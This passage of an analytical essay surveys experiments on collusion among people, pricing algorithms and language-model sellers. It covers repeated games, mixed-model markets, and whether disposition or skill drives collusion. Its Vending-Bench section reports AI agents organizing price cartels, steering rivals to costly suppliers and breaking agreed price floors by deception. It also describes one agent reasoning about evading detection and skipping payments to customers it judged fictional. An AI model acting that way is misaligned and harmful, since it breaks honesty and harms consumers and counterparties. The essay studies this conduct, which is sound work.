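In *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma. An Experiment*, Engel and Zhurakhovska study the same conflict between helping a partner and hurting an outsider. Haucap and colleagues based their design on a 2014 experiment by the same pair, in which an outsider lost money if either player or both cooperated. The more the outsider stood to lose, the less the players cooperated.

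### Generosity in repeated games

Most cartels last longer than one round, and even a selfish person may cooperate if the other can retaliate. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested whether generous people cooperate more when interactions are repeated. They had 278 people, mainly undergraduates from the Boston area, play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the other between 3 and 8, depending on the session. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another one. To imitate real-life misunderstandings, the computer reversed one choice in eight without telling the other player.

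Participants then played a dictator game with $6. The recipient was someone in a later experiment, so participants couldn't use the game to reward or punish their earlier partners.

People who gave more in the dictator game cooperated more when cooperating gave the other player only 3 units, which was too little for cooperation to be an equilibrium among selfish players. At the three higher benefits, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, giving did not predict cooperation. If anything, selfish participants were slightly less likely than generous ones to always defect.

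Altruism does not correlate with cooperation here because selfish players in the same session also have a reason to cooperate. When a player can give the other 8 units at a cost of 2, putting a weight (α) of 0.25 on the other's payoff is enough to make cooperation worthwhile even without future rounds. Asked about their motives, a large majority of players said that their own long-term earnings mattered more to them than helping the other player, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone.

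Another experiment of this kind used a repeated pricing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the pricing game, its 87 students at a university in Virginia could choose a high, medium or low price, and there was a 93 percent chance of another round. A week later they completed tasks that measured eight other characteristics, including patience, trust and planning ahead. As a test of altruism, they decided how much of $20 to donate to a children's charity.

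The students' donations, trust and planning ahead did not consistently predict whether they opened with a high price or whether a pair ended up keeping prices high. Pairs with more patient players and pairs with more men colluded more, though the effect of patience was less robust. The analysis involved 180 tests, so a few apparent effects would be expected by chance.

Reuben and Suetens had players make two choices, one that applied if the current round was the last and another that applied if it was not. A player who cooperates out of concern for the other player should cooperate in both cases. According to Dreber and colleagues, the results suggested that most players were selfish and cooperated to build a reputation.

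### Putting prosocial people together

These experiments matched people at random, which may hide the effect of dispositions. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025) point out in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* that a prosocial person may defect if they expect others to defect, while a selfish person may cooperate if they expect others to cooperate. One player's disposition would then reveal little about how that player behaves. They therefore sorted people into groups by disposition.

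Across all the experiments, 1,074 German students played prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned €15 if both cooperated and €10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned €25 and the cooperator nothing. The students first said what they would do in a single round if the other player had already cooperated. The 44 percent who would cooperate in return were classed as prosocial and the rest as selfish. The students then played 20 repeated games, with changing partners from a group that was entirely prosocial, entirely selfish or mixed.

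With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if δ, here the chance of another round, is at least 0.67. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of each game:

| | Selfish groups | Mixed groups | Prosocial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6, players know the type of group | 18% | 35% | 72% |
| δ = 0.6, players do not know | 22% | 46% | 68% |
| δ = 0.8, players know | 40% | 67% | 85% |

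Prosocial groups cooperated about four times as often as selfish groups at the lower δ. At the higher δ, where self-interest alone could sustain cooperation, they still cooperated twice as often. Telling players about their group made little difference, so the effect is not just due to prosocial players learning that they are grouped with each other.

Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.8 increased cooperation in selfish groups by 22 percentage points. Replacing a selfish group with a prosocial one at the higher δ added another 45 points, so the players' dispositions made a larger difference than this change in the rules of the game.

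The mixed groups help explain why other researchers found so little. At the lower δ, 47 percent of players in these groups cooperated in the first round of the first game, but an average of only 29 percent did so over the last ten games, which is not significantly more than in selfish groups. Most prosocial people cooperate only as long as others do. If 44 percent of people are prosocial, two people matched at random will both be prosocial only 19 percent of the time, and three will all be prosocial less than 9 percent of the time. These results fit the previous section's finding that concern for a rival helps collusion when it is mutual but can hinder it when only one seller has it.

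However, Kölle and colleagues did not measure the kind of concern that α describes. A player who cooperates gives up €10 so that the other gains €15, whether the other has cooperated or defected. Someone who simply cared about the other's payoff would treat the two cases alike, but 44 percent cooperated after the other had cooperated and only 7 percent after the other had defected. Most of the "prosocial" participants were returning a favour or following a norm rather than acting out of general concern for other people.

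Another task supports this interpretation. Participants divided 50 balls between two urns, and the rule was to use the urn that paid less. Prosocial participants put an average of 23 balls in that urn, and selfish participants put 15. Breaking the rule harmed nobody, so the prosocial groups differed from the selfish ones in respect for rules as well as in how they treated others. Either difference could have raised cooperation. In a market, respect for rules might lead a seller to keep to a cartel agreement, or to refuse to join one because it is illegal.

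### Two kinds of concern, and skill

These findings are compatible if prosociality is more than one trait. Concern for the other seller can keep prices high when a formula simulates the buyers, and guilt towards a victim can lower prices when the loss falls on a real person. Dictator games and allocation tasks measure a mix of the two, so a high score could be associated with more collusion in one experiment and less in another.

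It is also hard to predict whether sellers in a real market would care more about their rivals or their buyers. A sales manager may know competitors from trade fairs but never meet the people who pay the higher price, and so care more about the competitors. Shopkeepers may care more about their customers if they serve the same ones every day. Researchers could learn more by having participants divide money with a rival and with a buyer separately, before putting them in a market with both.

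Strategic skill is a further trait, and among students it seems to be largely unrelated to prosociality. In the experiments by Kölle and colleagues, prosocial participants solved 4.43 out of ten reasoning puzzles on average and selfish participants solved 4.49. Intelligence therefore can't explain the gap between their groups, but it can raise cooperation separately. Kölle and colleagues cite work by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, who found that intelligence promotes cooperation in repeated games. Among personality traits, Proto and co-authors found that conscientiousness reduced it, although one might expect conscientious people to make reliable partners. (The same distinction between disposition and skill comes up for language models.)

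Most participants in this research were students or online workers, and little was at stake. Participants earned about €9 on average in the market experiment by Engel and Ockenfels, and about $1.55 in the one on cartel votes. A manager who joins a real cartel may risk losing their career or going to prison, and must answer to colleagues and shareholders.

Managers are also not a random sample of people. Engel and Ockenfels suggest that a firm that wants to compete aggressively may choose an aggressive person to run it. In the delegation model from the previous section, by contrast, owners who compete on price do better with managers who go easy on rivals. In either case, the choice of manager would depend partly on what is profitable, so the mix of dispositions among people who set prices could be quite different from that among students in a laboratory.

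## Whether sellers must share an algorithm or model

The students in these experiments differed in how much they cared about others, but most of the pricing programs and language models described earlier competed against copies of themselves. Their similarity may explain why their prices stayed high. A seller facing its own copy doesn't need goodwill, because the copy will probably start from the same price and interpret and respond to price changes the same way. If so, collusion should weaken when competing shops buy their software from different companies.

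### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can coordinate without talking. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice that, even though many other places would work just as well. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*.

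Sellers who want a high price but cannot talk must settle on one of the many prices above the Nash price that would suit them all. Lee sets out the usual argument that tacit collusion requires sellers to find a common price and predict how rivals will react to an undercut, and that both are easier when the rivals follow the same decision rule.

Copies of a model can agree even without the reasoning Schelling described, in which two strangers have to think about what the other will expect. The copies may give the same answer because they are the same model answering the same question. In Lee's experiment, Gemini sellers opened at a price of 3.00 in all 220 cases and Claude sellers opened at 2.50 in all 220, even though these models generate their answers partly at random.

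However, a focal point can explain which price sellers settle on, but not why none of them undercuts it. Nobody gains by waiting at a different station from the stranger, but a seller does gain by charging a little less than the focal price.

### Four models in one market

Lee tested the argument in the logit market with four sellers, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee also set the models' reasoning before answering to the lowest available level, so larger models that reason more might price differently.

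Lee instructed each model to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention undercutting or coordination. The sellers saw all four prices from the last 20 periods and could carry over two short notes. Lee tried 11 combinations of models, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods, and measured the results over the last 50 periods. A run counted as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

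The third column gives the average Δ when the models in each mixture compete in same-model markets. If mixing made no difference, the mixture's Δ would be about the same as this average.

| Sellers | Δ | Average of same-model markets | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
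| 4 GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Whether the sellers all used the same model mattered much less than which model they used. Δ averaged 0.40 in the same-model markets and 0.31 across all the mixed markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of model had a large effect, which may be because the models differ in disposition or in skill.

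Mixed markets with two Gemini sellers were more collusive than the average of the single-model markets they combined, while those that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT were less so. Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts at the highest price and, like Claude, mostly stops reacting after about 30 periods, so prices stay high. These comparisons are uncertain because none of the seven is statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, and the effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs.

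The market with one seller of each model is the best evidence that variety helps buyers. Half of its runs ended near the Nash price, and its low Δ was significant in a second test, even after correction. But this market also had only one Gemini seller, which opened at a high price while the other three opened lower, and that could also explain the low Δ. A market with one Gemini seller and three Claude sellers would help separate the two explanations, but Lee ran only mixtures with equal numbers of each model.

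If a regulator had required sellers in each of these markets to use two different models, Δ would have averaged 0.36, only slightly less than the 0.40 in markets where sellers used the same model.

### Starting prices and late undercuts

Sellers did not need a shared starting price to collude. Gemini and Claude open with prices half a unit apart, yet together they produced the highest Δ, and all 20 of their runs settled. In 14 of those runs, the two models ended with nearly the same profit.

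A shared starting price can even hurt the sellers. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers settled at their shared opening price of 3.00. At that price, the demand formula implies that 93 percent of buyers buy nothing and each seller earns less than half the Nash profit. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, but a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. Only one of the runs that mixed Gemini with Claude ended so far above the joint-monopoly price, perhaps because those sellers had no common opening price.

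Running the same model did not guarantee a common price. Markets with four GPT sellers did not settle in any of their 20 runs, and prices mostly drifted above the joint-monopoly level. According to Lee, GPT sellers keep moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, the rivals respond, and the adjustments never stop. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. Among the markets without GPT, those with two models settled almost as often as those with one.

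Settled prices may also be vulnerable to undercutting. In periods 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. After period 30, Gemini sellers did so 22 percent of the time and Claude sellers 18 percent. If all four sellers charge the joint-monopoly price, one that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so such infrequent responses would do little to deter undercutting.

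Lee counted any price at least one cent lower as an undercut, so the sellers may have been ignoring small cuts that hardly affected them. A forced cut to 1.50 would show whether they retaliate against large cuts. The high prices may last only because the sellers have stopped reacting, which would not be collusion under the reward-punishment definition.

### The seller that raises the price earns less

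In the mixed markets, the models that kept prices high did not profit the most. In markets with two models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each DeepSeek seller 25 percent of the buyers and a profit of 0.197, and each Gemini seller 20 percent and 0.167. The DeepSeek sellers reached a Δ of 0.87, compared with 0.24 when they competed only with each other. When Fish and colleagues paired sellers that had different prompt wordings, the higher-priced seller also earned less.

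A seller could tolerate being undercut out of self-interest as well as generosity. The Gemini sellers reached a Δ of 0.59 in these markets, much better than they would have done by competing down to the Nash price. They would have earned 0.178 instead of 0.167 by matching DeepSeek's price of 1.79, but only if DeepSeek had not cut again, and DeepSeek was the model most likely to respond to a price cut with one of its own.

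Lee compares this to the old economic idea of price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others charge slightly less and take more of the customers. This pattern also complicates enforcement, because a regulator looking for the firm that raised the price would find Gemini, which gained the least of the three models that settled. The firm that gained the most had only followed the increase.

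### Patience and information

Lee varied the model and gave every seller the same goal and information. Keppo and colleagues instead varied how patient the sellers were and what they could see, using a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They told patient sellers to use a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones to use 0. They ran each pairing ten times and stopped a run after 1,000 periods, or earlier if the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods.

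The table adds the Δ that two sellers would earn if both charged the average price. The runs in the two Q-learning rows never settled, so those rows give the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last period, which somewhat understates the average price.

| Sellers | Price | Above the Nash price | Δ at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% | 0 |
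| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Both patient, models of different sizes | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| Patient model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | |
| Patient model and Q-learning program that still learns | 1.58 | 8% | |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion. But the pair of short-sighted sellers charged the least, even though the two were exactly alike. The mixed pair's price of 1.62 is almost halfway between the two matched pairs' prices, as one would expect if each seller's patience affected the price but whether the sellers were equally patient did not.

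The mixed pair may not have been colluding. If a short-sighted seller always charges the price that earns it the most that round, given its rival's price, then by the demand formula a patient rival earns the most by charging about 1.64. The short-sighted seller's best reply to that is about 1.55. In a typical run, the patient seller charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. A patient, selfish seller can thus raise both prices without threatening its rival. Like Gemini in Lee's markets, it benefits from doing so but earns less than the seller that follows.

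The experiment on information has a similar ambiguity. In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices chose 1.60 and stayed there. Its better-informed rival tried 1.65, got no response and eventually settled at 1.55. This fits Stigler's view that sellers collude only if they can detect undercutting. But the experiment did not include a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices. If such a pair had also charged about 1.58 or less, the lack of information would explain the low price better than the difference between the sellers.

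A smaller test with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, seems to weaken the case for diversity further. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the joint-monopoly price of 1.93. A patient and a short-sighted seller charged 2.00, and a pair with unequal information charged 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count these lower prices as weaker collusion, but the differences between the sellers brought them closer to the profit of a perfect cartel. If both sellers charge 2.31, Δ is only 0.14 because so many buyers leave, whereas at 2.00 it is 0.96.

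Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient copies of the same DeepSeek model. Three copies charged 2.00, the joint-monopoly price for three sellers. Four took much longer to settle and charged 1.63, and five did not settle within 1,000 periods. The lowest of the five prices in the last period averaged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues describe this as 3 percent above the competitive level, but they use the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price for five is about 1.31, so even the lowest price was about 15 percent above it. Adding copies made coordination harder, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

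### Different code

The low prices against the Q-learning programs don't establish that sellers need the same kind of algorithm, though they seem to be the clearest sign of it. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the language model's stable prices were a signal of cooperation that the Q-learning program could not interpret. But Q-learning programs also do badly with unfamiliar partners that run identical code. When Calvano and colleagues and Eschenbaum and colleagues switched partners between trained pairs, most or all of the extra profit disappeared. These programs need a shared training history, which the language model did not have with them.

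However, the pairing of different model sizes suggests that sellers need not share a model. Prices were almost as high as with two identical models, though the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. In a typical run, the larger model first held its price steady while the smaller one experimented. Once the smaller model had settled near 1.80, the larger one moved to 1.75 and took more of the buyers. But both models belong to the same family and learned to reason from the same parent model, so they may be quite alike.

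Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested pairs of models from different companies. Their sellers chose how much to produce of several products, and colluded by dividing the market so that each specialized in different products. The researchers scored each run from 1, for competitive, to 4, for severe collusion. The table compares each mixed pair with the average of the two same-model pairs, with 15 runs for each pairing:

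| Pair | Mixed pair | Average of same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.07 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no sign that using different models reliably disrupts collusion. Differences between sellers may even make it easier to divide a market. In the earlier experiment they built on, the sellers had different costs, and each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. The unequal costs gave them a focal point for dividing the market, which identical sellers would have lacked.

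Sellers that use identical copies of a simpler learning program usually compete. Bichler and colleagues had seven standard algorithms sell identical products in every pairing for ten million periods. Prices stayed above the competitive range in one of the seven pairings of identical algorithms and two of the 21 pairings of different ones.

They also mixed language-model sellers that received different information and chose prices in different ways. One saw the full price history and set a high price. The other could not see its rival's prices, but learned from its own profits how high it could price while still undercutting its rival. The high-priced seller occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. These prices never settle, but both sellers' prices can stay above cost. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) likewise concludes that asymmetric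 pricing technology can increase collusion.

In German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose only when both stations adopted pricing software. Keppo and colleagues read this as a hint that sellers need to be alike, but the data did not show which programs the stations had bought, so the two may have used different ones. The finding fits equally well with the idea that both sellers need to be able to react quickly.

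The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that sellers need the same code or the same opening price to collude. Patience and information matter more, but their effect seems to depend on how much of them each seller has. Being equally impatient does not make two sellers better at colluding.

### Sellers that make the same mistakes

When sellers use software to guess what each customer will pay, similarity between their algorithms can be enough to raise prices. Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, model two firms that sell the same product and decide separately for each customer whether to offer a discount. In this model, prices can rise even if the firms don't interact repeatedly, retaliate or learn from each other.

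Suppose three quarters of customers would pay 3 and the rest would pay only 1, and the product costs nothing to supply. Each firm's program guesses which kind of customer it is facing and is right 80 percent of the time. The firm charges 3 or 1 accordingly. When the offers differ, nine out of ten customers who could afford either take the cheaper one, and the rest buy at the higher price. The results depend on whether the two programs make their mistakes independently or are identical:

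| | Independent programs | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit per customer | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Average price paid by customers willing to pay 3 | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Share of the other customers who can buy | 96% | 80% |

With independent programs, a customer whom one firm wrongly charges 3 can often get the discount from the other. Identical programs make the same mistake, so the customer can't get the discount from either firm. The firms also can't accidentally undercut each other. Jo and colleagues prove that consumers are always worse off when the programs' errors are more closely correlated, as long as both firms follow their programs. The firms benefit from this correlation only if customers are sensitive enough to price, because otherwise a firm loses little when it is undercut.

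In this example, both firms would even earn more from an identical program that is right 60 percent of the time than from independent ones that are right 70 percent of the time. Jo and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with Californian census data. Each firm predicted people's incomes with one of two statistical methods, and the less accurate method produced more similar errors. Both firms earned more if both used that method, provided the full price was high enough and customers were price-sensitive.

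Jo and colleagues suggest that shared pretrained models could also cause correlated errors, but their simulations varied the statistical method and the training data instead. Lee's same-model markets test more directly what happens when competing sellers delegate to one pretrained model. Sellers in those markets captured anywhere from most of the monopoly gain with Claude to none of it with GPT. They all faced the same anonymous buyers, so they had no individual customers to misjudge. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a shared model would raise personalized prices.

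American courts often treat actions against a firm's own interest as evidence of an agreement, and Jo and colleagues suggest that choosing a less accurate program to match a competitor might qualify. If only one firm switches, it loses profit because its errors are still independent of its rival's. It recovers the loss only if the rival switches too.

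## Whether disposition or strategic skill explains which models collude

In Lee's same-model markets, four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit from monopoly and four GPT sellers captured none. Every seller had the same goal and the same information, so the difference must come from the models. One model may have more strategic skill, making it better at predicting that a price cut will bring retaliation. Or the models may differ in disposition, for instance in how much weight they give a rival's profit or how readily they break a rule for money.

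### What each explanation predicts

If the models differ only in skill and none of them cares about its rivals, then models that reason equally well about strategy should charge similar prices, whichever company trained them. A skilled model should also undercut its rivals in a round it knows is the last, because they can't retaliate. And it should price at or below the joint-monopoly price, since a higher price earns less even if every rival matches it.

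If the models reason equally well but differ in disposition, they should charge different prices despite similar scores on tests of strategy. Their behavior should still differ when they have nothing to gain from restraint, as in a last round or a dictator game.

Under the skill explanation, greater skill could either raise or lower prices. It can raise them if it helps a seller foresee a price war, as it may have done for the managers studied by Han, Huffman and Liu. But an even more skilful seller may notice that its rivals never retaliate, and undercut them. So a finding that better models charge more, or less, would on its own be only weak evidence for or against the skill explanation.

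### Bigger models and higher prices

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested eight models in the logit market, each time using three copies of the same model. The three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) priced above the Nash level, while four of the five open models priced below it.

Some models' prices below the Nash level are weak evidence that skill explains collusion, because a skilled selfish seller would avoid such prices too. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an average Δ of −1.57. With three sellers, Δ is about −0.92 when profit is zero, so these sellers must have sold below cost at least some of the time. Incompetence is enough to explain that, but it doesn't explain why the competent models settled above the Nash price instead of at it. Size is also a poor guide among the open models, since Mistral 7B, the only one that priced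 above the Nash level, was one of the smallest.

A more skilled seller may also take a larger share of the profit without moving the price much. In the market where Keppo and colleagues paired models of different sizes, the larger model wrote that pricing just below its rival's 1.80 would win a good part of the market and still avoid a price war. If its written reasoning reflects how it chose its price, it was undercutting its rival while protecting the high price.

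### Vending machines with email

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has seen newer models collude openly. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several language models, typically four, each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. According to *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and has to close after ten days in a row without paying. It buys stock from suppliers, sets its own prices and can see the other machines' prices and stock. The agents can also send each other emails, money and goods.

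The instructions tell each model to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance after a year. Li and colleagues searched most of the archived instructions and found nothing in them for or against collusion.

According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in one round and organized a price cartel. Li and colleagues reproduce an email in which it told Gemini 3 Pro that it and two others had been discussing prices. It proposed $2.50 for standard items such as chips and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3, and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with concern for their profits.

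Later Claude models differed considerably in how they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than earlier models and performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that when the later Claude Fable 5 ran five times in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

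In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so 12 runs each are too few to be confident that the models differ. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal, but it still tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email as Opus 4.8.

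The Arena runs fit poorly with the idea that the best strategist forms the cartels. Fable 5 initiated all of the collusion and finished last, behind GPT-5.5, which refused every invitation to collude.

Li and colleagues looked for a link between skill and misaligned emails in a larger set of 20 runs, with 13 models and 2,583 emails. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, and 12.6 percent of emails did. They ranked 12 of the models by how much money each made when it ran a machine without competitors. The ranking did not predict which models sent more misaligned emails (a correlation of −0.07).

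That result is weaker evidence about collusion than it seems, because only about a fifth of the misaligned emails (roughly 70) involved collusion. Most of the others contained false claims. With only 12 models, the correlation would also have to exceed about 0.59 to be statistically significant. A moderate link between skill and collusion could easily have gone undetected.

Li and colleagues did find signs that the models that propose cartels do so on purpose, whatever the reason. They had another language model read summaries of each sender's reasoning. Of 218 misaligned emails with a summary, 33 followed reasoning that explicitly stated the misaligned intent, and these were concentrated among the attempts to collude. None of the 131 false claims followed such reasoning.

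### A price floor of $2.15

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a round with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days at this price. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

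A cent can matter a great deal when the drinks are identical. Suppose three customers arrive and the machines charge the same price, so that each sells one bottle and earns 65 cents. If one machine charges $2.14 and all three customers notice, it sells three bottles at a margin of 64 cents and earns $1.92, while the other two earn nothing. (If everyone really were about to sell out, as Sol promised, the cut would mainly let Sol sell out first.)

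TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke truces with its competitors. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Other reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), named Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone.

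Proposing a cartel is weak evidence that an agent is cooperative, and breaking one is weak evidence that it is selfish. A seller loses nothing by sending an email, so even one with no concern for its rivals would propose a price floor whenever a rival might accept. In the example with three customers, the machine that undercuts gains $1.27 and the other two lose $1.30 between them. A seller would have to care about its rivals almost as much as about itself (an α of about 0.98) to refuse to undercut out of concern for them alone. If Sol planned the cut when it made the proposal, its conduct does suggest dishonesty, which is different from a lack of generosity.

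The betrayal also doesn't show that Sol was a poor strategist. The agents can see each other's prices, so the others could discover the cut and respond. Three sellers of identical products can keep a high price if δ is at least 0.67, and machines that can change their prices every day should have a much higher δ. But the simulation has a known last day. Selfish sellers who all reasoned backwards from that day would never keep to a price floor, so the first seller to break one may have followed this reasoning further than the others.

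Fable 5's plans give a better idea of its motives. When it considered price-fixing, it wrote about its own margins and the risk of getting caught. In another case it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In one run it first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs found that the model refused to commit insurance fraud even when pushed, and speculates that it avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does harm. If so, the relevant disposition is a willingness to bend rules, which has little to do with caring about rivals.

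Fable 5 also knew that it was in a simulation, and once reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. Cotten and colleagues found that people collude more when the consumer is a robot, so a model that regards its customers as fictional might charge them higher prices than it would charge real ones. The instruction to do whatever it takes may have a similar effect, because a model could read it as permission.

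These agents can also propose prices to each other in plain language, so their cartels are explicit collusion. A model that proposes a price floor by email might be no better than others at keeping prices high without communicating. GPT-5.5 may have had the skill to collude without communicating and declined only the explicit invitation to collude.

### Equal skill, unequal cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It tested 25 models from seven companies on the same 38 standard games, most lasting ten rounds, and scored strategy separately from cooperation.

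The models scored fairly similarly in games that test strategic reasoning, such as guessing what others will guess. Their strategic depth scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 11 percent of the average. But in the prisoner's dilemma and related games, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. If skill explained cooperation, models with such similar strategic scores should not have differed so much in how often they cooperated.

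Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, the two extremes, faced different opponents, but that can't account for the gap between them. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano did so 2 percent of the time. Affonso tested nine of the most advanced models, including Opus 4.6, only once in each combination and only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other.

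The models knew how many rounds they would play, so Affonso's data also show whether they still cooperated in the last round, when no later round could reward it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. A skilled selfish player would do the same if it expected its opponent to reward cooperation until then. Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round one and still did so 57 percent of the time in round ten, when people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time.

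Self-interest can't explain cooperation in round ten. Concern for the other player could, but Opus 4.6 cooperated less than 5 percent of the time after a defection, which a player with a steady concern for others would not do. It behaved more like the prosocial students in the experiments by Kölle and colleagues, who mostly returned favours. Affonso also allows that such models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end.

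Models that cooperated more also did not demand less in games where two players divide a sum of money. Cooperation therefore seems to be a narrower trait than prosociality, and a poor substitute for a dictator game for measuring generosity.

Cheaper versions of Gemini and Claude reached a similar Δ in Lee's markets (0.72 and 0.79), so the difference between the two models may not show up in prices. Nobody has shown that the cheaper versions approach a last round in the same way as the larger ones. If they do, a model that avoids undercutting only while that is profitable and one that avoids it regardless can charge much the same price, as long as neither knows when the market will close. An observer could then tell them apart only by announcing which round is the last.

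### New versions, new habits

Cooperation also changed between model generations, in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. General progress in reasoning cannot explain both changes, so training is a more likely cause.

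Affonso concludes that the company that trained a model is a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. But the ranges for OpenAI (1.5 to 54 percent) and Google (8 to 57 percent) are almost the same, and the company seems to matter mainly because Anthropic's models are all fairly cooperative, at 39 to 72 percent. In the vending simulations, Li and colleagues found that the share of misaligned emails varied much more between models from the same company than between companies. A buyer of pricing software could not assume much from the developer's name or the previous version's behaviour.

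Within a family, larger models cooperated more often. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano. Larger models are usually also more skilled, so in these families the disposition and skill explanations predict the same result.

### Collusion that outlives its reward

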